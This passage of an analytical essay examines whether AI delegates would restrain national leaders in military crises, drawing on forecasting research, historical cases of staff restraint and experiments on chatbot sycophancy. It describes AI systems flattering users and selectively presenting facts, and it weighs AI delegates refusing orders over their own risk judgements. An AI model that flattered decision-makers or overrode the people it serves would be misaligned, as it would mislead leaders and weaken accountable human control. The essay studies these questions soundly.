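If a leader's limit on acceptable risk stays the same and staying out is safe, the effect of information depends on whether the average risk is above or below that limit. If it is above, she would stay out without the information, so learning more can only increase the risk she takes. If it is below, she would act anyway, and the information can only reduce her risk by leading her to stay out in some cases.

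Something similar can happen in Slantchev and Tarar's model. Suppose the prime minister starts out 70% sure that her rival's navy is strong. Her best choice is to offer him 60, and there is no war. Her delegate can't tell for certain whether the navy is strong, but it can sort such crises into two equal groups, in which the chance of a strong navy is 50% and 90%. In the first group she now offers 30, and half of those crises end in war. Across both groups, her average gain rises from 40 to 42.5, and the risk of war rises from zero to 25%. If the delegate could tell for certain, there would again be no war.

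Estimates that are right only on average are worse still. Suppose every crisis carries a 10% risk of war, but the delegate puts it at 4% half the time and 16% the other half, so its average estimate is right. The leader enters only the crises rated at 4%, because they look safest, and these are the ones in which the delegate underestimates the danger. She enters half of all crises, each with a 10% risk, so her risk of war is 5% per crisis that arises.

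The prime minister who kept her frigates in port resembles the leader in the first column of the table, since she held back because she didn't know how great the danger was. A leader who assumes that most confrontations end well is closer to the one in the second. Whether accurate assessments would restrain leaders in practice therefore depends partly on how confident officials are without them, and on how they respond to a numerical estimate of the risk.

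### Numbers and overconfidence

Vague language can make a plan seem safer than its planners think it is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that in 1961 American military planners privately gave the invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs wrote that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought people would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

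*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether stating probabilities as numbers makes officials more cautious. Many intelligence analysts avoid numbers because they fear that a precise figure looks more scientific than it is and will encourage leaders to act on it. The researchers gave students at two American military colleges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, imaginary decisions such as whether to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were, troops were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. All rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting.

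Among 199 officials at one college, who considered only the hostage rescue, numbers lowered average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also lowered support among 1,458 people recruited online, by 0.45 points across three kinds of decision. But among 208 officials at the other college, support fell by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. So there was some evidence that numbers made people more cautious, and none that they made people bolder.

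The effect was weakest in the most optimistic versions of the decisions, where numbers made no clear difference to either the officials or the online group. This suggests that a number might not hold back the prime minister, whose delegate gave her a very favourable one.

The mission may also have sounded more dangerous in numbers than in words. The written version called harm to civilians "unlikely", and the numerical version put it at 35%. Friedman and colleagues cite a review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. If so, some participants became more cautious because they learned that the risk was higher than they thought, not because it was given as a number. That would still be a good reason to use numbers, since Kennedy seems to have made the same kind of mistake. But numbers wouldn't then help a leader who had already understood the words correctly.

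A second experiment showed a drawback of asking officials to produce the numbers themselves. Participants answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages made more extreme judgements than those who chose from a list of phrases, and their accuracy scores were 14% worse, mainly because of the weakest forecasters. An AI delegate that supplied the numbers might avoid this problem if its numbers were well calibrated.

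In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) later measured overconfidence on a much larger scale. He collected about 63,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

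Friedman graded the officials with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and what turned out to be true. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% every time. They did know something, because they usually gave true statements higher odds than false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores.

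A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). The improvement is impressive for two minutes of reading, but they would still have scored better by always answering 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

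These were quick answers to a survey, and official forecasts may be quite different. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were not confident enough. He also advises officials to put the chance of something they think unlikely closer to 40% than to 10%. That may be sensible for the sort of question he asked, but a leader who applied it to the chance that a naval patrol starts a war would consider every patrol too dangerous to send.

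Friedman measured what officials believed, not what they would do. Leaders who become less sure that an attack will succeed will probably be more cautious, but they may be bolder if they become less sure that a confrontation will end badly. In 1938 an accurate estimate of what German bombers could do would have made Chamberlain less afraid of war.

Leaders who know that the odds are uncertain may also decide that the prize is worth the risk. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, and some analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Barack Obama ordered the raid and later called it "a 55-45 situation".

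### Warnings that leaders already had

An accurate assessment can restrain a leader only if it reaches her and she believes it. Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon held the SIGMA wargames, which were about a growing American war in Vietnam. The very senior players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. Each game took almost a thousand hours of work to design and run. One of the 1964 games had three teams of about 15 people, according to the archive record for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*.

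*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes how wargames repeatedly indicated that bombing would not defeat the North, that a limited war would become a long one, and that Washington would not be able to control how it escalated. As early as 1962, players concluded that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time". The director of a 1964 game thought North Vietnam could probably withstand any air attacks and raids that the South could then carry out.

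Some players took the results seriously. The CIA director, John McCone, and the under-secretary of state, George Ball, recorded that the games had made them less confident in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks when a wargame had just shown that they wouldn't work. But LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, dismissed the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the games underrated airpower. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

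An AI delegate might have avoided some of these problems by briefing Johnson directly and producing all the damage calculations McNamara wanted. But anyone who dislikes a forecast can object to a model's assumptions about airpower as easily as to a wargame's. JPMorgan's risk officer similarly called an unwelcome estimate "garbage". A better forecast might not have changed Bundy's mind either, since he recommended bombing without being confident that it would work.

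Some warnings are hard to accept because of what they imply. In 1964, researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Pentagon, told John McNaughton, an assistant defence secretary, that many South Vietnamese saw their government as an American puppet. McNaughton couldn't believe them. According to a panel at the Hoover Institution, he replied that if they were right, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war".

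Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies produced both a false alarm and a sound warning. In 2002, analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts might have done better if they had compared several possible uses for the tubes, instead of asking how likely Iraq was to be building a bomb.

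The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the intelligence agencies' views, gave the sound warning in two assessments in January 2003. It expected building a stable democracy in Iraq to be long, difficult and probably turbulent. It also saw a significant chance that Iraqi groups would fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it. The invasion went ahead two months later. According to Friedman, senior officials in the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

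More accurate intelligence about the weapons might have done more to prevent the war than this warning did. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser argue that officials made the case that Iraq had weapons look reliable when it rested on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. They suggest that if people had known how weak the case was, even those who still thought the weapons probably existed might have found an invasion harder to justify. A president can accept a war's costs, or tell himself they will be smaller than predicted, but going to war without a reason that Congress and the public will accept is much harder.

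Ignored warnings are a biased sample, as are long wars and financial collapses, because when a leader heeds a warning there is no disaster to explain. Vietnam and Iraq show that very senior people can receive a good assessment and go ahead anyway, but they don't show how often this happens.

### How well AI forecasts in 2026

AI systems now forecast many public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they led by only 0.26, which was not a statistically significant lead (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

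Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute notes that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that AI systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

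Some of this skill may come from using other people's forecasts. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, examined 527 forecasters on questions where they could see a market price, which reflects other people's estimates of the odds. None demonstrably beat that price. A prime minister deciding in secret whether to send three frigates has no such price to consult.

The typical questions are also very different from hers. Metaculus's examples from its spring contest include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Forecasters can consult long records of similar events for both questions, and the answers arrive within months. But in a crisis, the rival may be trying to mislead the delegate about what he will do, and his decision may depend on what she does next.

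Forecasting scores are also a very poor measure of how well anyone estimates rare disasters. Suppose the true chance that a certain kind of crisis leads to nuclear war is 1%, and one forecaster always puts it at 1% while another puts it at 0.1%. Over many such crises, the first would have an average Brier score of 0.00990 and the second 0.00998. The second forecaster's tenfold error worsens the score by less than 0.0001, about 1/200 of the improvement from Friedman's two minutes of reading. Until one of these crises leads to nuclear war, the second forecaster has the better score.

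Running more simulated crises adds little evidence about real ones. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulated crises with AI models, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. Keay wants leaders to use such simulations to explore how a crisis might unfold, not to predict the outcome, and he warns against overconfidence in simple models of war.

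That is a sensible use for them, especially if they reveal a dangerous path that nobody had considered. But hundreds of runs that draw on the same doctrine, historical cases and wargames are not independent observations. A leader who read that nuclear use usually stayed limited could easily take it as a reason to risk more.

An AI delegate could still be very useful for assessing the more common events in a crisis. Ships collide, pilots fly too close and governments recall their ambassadors often enough to leave a record, so the delegate might estimate the chance of a collision at the shoal quite well. But an honest estimate of the chance that a collision leads to nuclear war might range from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The prime minister would know little more about the worst outcome than she did when the admiral told her he couldn't guarantee what would happen.

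## Would human staff restrain a leader better than an AI delegate?

The prime minister kept her frigates in port because an admiral couldn't guarantee what would happen. So whether an AI delegate makes her bolder depends on what her human staff would have done in its place. She loses much of a restraint only if the AI replaces an admiral who speaks his mind, rather than one who tells her what she wants to hear.

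Officials who dislike a leader's plan can object, delay, leak, resign or refuse. In 1980 Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, objected to President Jimmy Carter's plan to rescue American hostages in Iran by force and resigned over it. Carter went ahead anyway, and eight American servicemen died in the failed mission. A leak may have achieved more in March 1968, when The New York Times revealed that the generals wanted another 206,000 troops for Vietnam. The outcry made it harder for President Lyndon Johnson to agree, and he sent only a small fraction of them.

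In September 1970, President Richard Nixon ordered air strikes on Palestinian hijackers in Jordan. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, opposed the strikes and delayed them by blaming bad weather until Nixon dropped the idea. Laird told this story himself, so it may flatter him, but it is a clearer example of staff restraining a head of government than the four cases people usually cite.

### Four famous cases

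On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Popular accounts credit Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, with stopping the captain, Valentin Savitsky, from firing it. In the best-known version, which Mozgovoi published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), practice depth charges were exploding around the submerged submarine when Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and surfaced.

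The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different version, from the commander of another submarine. He said the worst moment came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights, firing their cannon. Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back.

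The accounts also differ on whether the order reached the torpedo crew and how much authority Arkhipov had. Peace News reports that Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent to fire, while the Archive notes that a captain who believed he was at war could use his weapons. None of the men who described the exchange on the tower had seen it, and Arkhipov's only public account leaves out his own part.

If the second version is right, Arkhipov prevented a disaster by noticing a signal lamp, and a machine could have noticed it too. But the blocked stairway also gave him time to speak, which he would not have had if an AI delegate had passed on the orders instantly.

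In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported American missile launches that hadn't happened. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, told his superiors he thought the alarm was false. This took courage, because the system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment. Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war single-handed, since at least three levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans were to launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. His case is a good reason to have a person check what an AI delegate reports. Because he overruled a machine rather than a leader, it is little evidence of whether staff can hold back a leader who wants to act.

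The third case comes from August 1974, when Nixon was about to resign over the Watergate scandal. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, later said he had told the military not to act on any White House order that hadn't come through him, and to send it to him instead. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, identifies Schlesinger as the source of the first press reports. The new president, Gerald Ford, called his behaviour "inexcusable".

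History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* casts doubt on the story, because no documents support it and the messages that went out that week were routine. Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Schlesinger's message "ridiculous", since no officer would have acted outside the chain of command. Schlesinger could have given the instruction aloud, so the lack of documents doesn't settle the matter. But there is no evidence that Nixon planned to use the military to stay in office, so even if Schlesinger did give the instruction, it may not have restrained Nixon from anything.

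General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Donald Trump, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021. American intelligence indicated that China feared an attack, and Milley assured the Chinese general that none was coming. After the second call, he met officers to go over the procedure for launching nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control*, he told them, "No matter what you're told, you do the procedure." The Japan Times (2021), citing a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he told them to consult him before carrying out any order to attack and had each of them agree aloud.

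The chairman advises the president by law but is not in the chain of command. Milley told the Senate that he had only refreshed his staff's memory and had never tried to usurp authority (Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021)). He added that eleven people had joined him on the January call. Christopher Miller, then acting defence secretary, told Fox News that he hadn't authorised the calls and accused Milley of insubordination. Two days later, according to KVIA, Miller acknowledged that he probably wouldn't have heard about such routine contacts.

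Milley also testified that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China. If he was right, the calls calmed a frightened rival without restraining the president. An AI delegate could send the same message, but a foreign general might find it easier to believe an officer he already knew. Milley later faced consequences for his actions when Trump's new defence secretary removed his security detail and ordered an investigation in January 2025 (Shane (2025), in *Hegseth strips Milley of security detail, orders investigation*). Officers who saw this may be slower to speak up.

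None of these four cases clearly shows a subordinate stopping a head of government from starting or widening a confrontation. Such restraint may not be rare, though, because an adviser who talks a leader out of something in private has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### When staff push the other way

Officials mostly influence leaders through ordinary advice. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) examined records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used the careers and backgrounds of 1,134 participants to estimate how hawkish each one was, meaning how readily they favoured force. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after allowing for his own views.

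The president's choice of advisers might explain part of this pattern, although Jost and colleagues tried to account for that choice. If advisers do have this much influence, cautious ones restrain a president and hawkish ones make him more aggressive. An AI delegate could then make a government more or less aggressive, depending on which advisers it replaced.

A group doesn't necessarily correct the mistakes of one person. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that tend to make people favour conflict: valuing an offer less because an enemy made it, assuming that an enemy intended all the harm he caused, and gambling to avoid a loss. Groups, with or without a leader, were just as biased as individuals. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

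Group discussion helps most when people make different mistakes. Suppose each of five advisers has a 30% chance of misjudging a crisis. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 16% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time. Five copies of the same AI model would probably be closer to the second case. A prime minister who asked five of them about the shoal might get the same wrong answer five times and treat their agreement as evidence that it was right.

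Kertzer and colleagues didn't test whether groups correct a leader's belief that she can stop a crisis whenever she likes. An admiral who has seen a collision at sea might be better at correcting that belief than the biases they tested, but only if the leader includes him in the discussion. Jost and colleagues recount that Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. McDermott (2026) writes in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that Carter, tired of Vance's objections to the rescue mission, held the decisive meetings when Vance was away.

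McDermott expects the problem to be much worse in personalist regimes, where power rests with one leader instead of with institutions. Such leaders tend to be overconfident, partly because confidence helped them win power. They choose advisers for loyalty over competence, and those advisers rarely challenge them for fear of losing their jobs or lives, so the leaders' overconfidence grows.

Asking a leader to list the reasons he might be wrong, or appointing someone to argue the other side, can reduce overconfidence. McDermott acknowledges that the leaders who most need these methods are the least likely to use them. She draws on existing research and doesn't measure how much worse personalist leaders are. But if she is right, an AI delegate could help these leaders most, because it has no job or family to protect and could tell a dictator things his generals wouldn't dare to say.

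### Machines that flatter

AI systems can flatter leaders without being afraid of them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

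A dispute over a shoal differs from a quarrel between friends, but both usually end only when someone is willing to compromise. A prime minister who discussed the dispute with a flattering delegate every evening might become less willing to do so, even if the delegate never recommended force.

Sycophantic chatbots can also make people more certain of their opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the ones that disagreed very biased. The sycophantic chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused the increase in certainty, while their praise mainly made the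 conversations more enjoyable.

An AI delegate could make the prime minister more certain by mentioning the rival's fuel shortage and leaving out his new missiles, even if every sentence in its report were true. Someone checking its reports for compliments would therefore miss the main danger.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) found in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot can have this effect without being told to flatter. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with help from an AI. An ordinary chatbot hindered them and raised their confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who instead saw randomly chosen examples that fitted the true rule were five times as likely to discover it.

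These experiments show that flattery from a machine can make ordinary people more certain of their views, and that people like the machine more when it flatters them. None of the experiments involved officials or the use of force, and most measured beliefs just after a short conversation. A leader who could choose between delegates might well keep the one that agreed with her, much as people in the die-roll experiments preferred agents that would cheat.

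Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, that an AI system can mislead a dictator even if nobody has trained it to please him. Autocrats struggle to find out what is happening in their countries because censorship and fear keep people from telling them. An AI system seems to bypass frightened officials, but it learns from data that the same censorship and fear have distorted. It may therefore repeat the regime's assumptions to the leader, who takes them for independent confirmation.

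Suppose the rival in the shoal dispute is a dictator whose captains report their ships ready for sea because he punishes those who don't. His AI delegate adds up the reports and estimates that his navy can hold the shoal. He might have doubted an admiral who told him this, knowing that admirals say such things to avoid punishment, but the delegate seems to have no motive to lie. He acts on its estimate, and his officials then report a success, which is added to the delegate's data.

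The argument is persuasive for information a government gets mainly from its own people, but weaker for what satellites and foreign sources can reveal, such as the number of ships in the other side's port. Farrell, Newman and Wallace also reasoned from how such systems work and did not test whether any autocrat had become more confident because of one.

### Four delegates and one order

Much therefore depends on how a government designs its delegate. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the prime minister wants the frigates to push through a line of barges at night. She thinks this carries a 2% risk of war, and she won't knowingly accept more than 5%. The true risk is 8% if a delegate handles the ships and 12% if her human staff do.

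| Delegate | Risk she believes after consulting it | What she then does | True risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply obeys | 2% | Gives the order | 8% |
| Obeys, but states the risk plainly | 8%, if she trusts the estimate | Holds back | None from this order |
| Flatters her | 1% | Gives the order | 8% |
| Refuses without explaining why | 2% | Gives up, or turns to her staff | None, or 12% |

The first three delegates leave the leader free to act. The obedient one also doesn't correct her mistake, just as a timid officer wouldn't. The flattering one makes her mistake worse by convincing her that the risk is only 1%. The actual risk on the first night stays the same, but she is more likely to order something more dangerous on the second night.

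The candid delegate changes her mind but leaves the decision to her. It also fits the meaning of "faithful" better than the obedient delegate does, because she wants to avoid a war as well as stop the building work. But if she averages her own 2% and its 8%, she gets 5%, which is just within her limit, and she gives the order.

An AI delegate's candid risk estimate can restrain a leader more if other people see it. If the cabinet also receives the estimate, a minister can ask the leader why she wants to run an 8% risk of war. If the government keeps it on file, she knows that investigators will read it in any later inquiry. An admiral's doubts can reach the cabinet too, but the leader can more easily claim afterwards that she misunderstood a conversation than a recorded estimate.

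Even a candid delegate can't do some things that staff can, such as resign in protest. When Vance resigned, the public learned that a senior official thought the president was wrong. A delegate has nothing to give up, and nobody would notice if it left. A government would also be very unlikely to buy a delegate that leaked information. Engineers could build in a delay, such as an hour between an order and its execution, but governments want these systems largely because they are fast.

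The delegate that refuses limits the leader most. If she then gives up, there is no war, but if she has her staff carry out the order instead, the risk of war rises from 8% to 12%. Refusal therefore reduces the overall risk only if she would turn to her staff less than two-thirds of the time, because two-thirds of 12% is 8%. A delegate that explained its refusal would do better, since she might hold back once she knew the true risk, though most of the benefit would then come from telling her the risk rather than from refusing.

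### Should a delegate be able to refuse?

The argument that human staff can restrain a leader by refusing orders is strongest for crimes, rather than for risky decisions. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order, such as one to shoot shipwrecked sailors in the water. A leader who wants to commit a large-scale crime needs many people to take part, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed as readily as the machines in the die-roll experiments, that protection would largely disappear.

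The main objection to letting a delegate refuse orders is that it takes power from people the public can hold to account. Voters can remove a prime minister who blunders at the shoal, but not the delegate or the engineers who decided what it would refuse, who may work for a company in another country. Ford and Miller were angry at the idea that appointed officials had put themselves between a president and the armed forces. A private company that could do the same would be much harder to defend.

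A machine's refusal would also be harder to work around than a person's. If one captain refuses an order, the navy can send another, and a court can later decide whether the first was right. If every ship used the same AI delegate, they would all refuse at once. That is a great advantage if the order is to commit a massacre. But if the rival has attacked first and the delegate mistakes lawful defence for a crime, the whole fleet would be unable to defend itself. A rival who learned what triggers a refusal could try to cause one, for instance by putting civilians on the barges.

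These objections are much stronger against refusing an order because it is too risky than against refusing one because it is plainly criminal. An officer who thinks an order is lawful but unwise can object or resign, but normally has to carry it out, and rightly so, because weighing the shoal against the danger of war is a political judgement. Under the same rule, a delegate would state the risk and then obey, refusing only what the law clearly forbids. Many orders would still be neither clearly lawful nor clearly forbidden. Pushing through the barges might be lawful if their crews had time to get out of the way and unlawful if they didn't, and the delegate might not know whether they did.

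A government could instead require a second person to approve dangerous orders. PolitiFact describes an American proposal that would put the defence secretary and the attorney general in the chain of command for nuclear weapons, with the attorney general certifying that an order complied with the laws of war. Congress has not enacted it. A similar rule could stop an AI delegate from moving warships into disputed waters until a named minister had confirmed the order. The minister would answer to parliament, and the company that built the delegate would have no say. But a minister who owes his job to the prime minister may confirm whatever she wants, and a personalist leader would appoint someone willing to do so.
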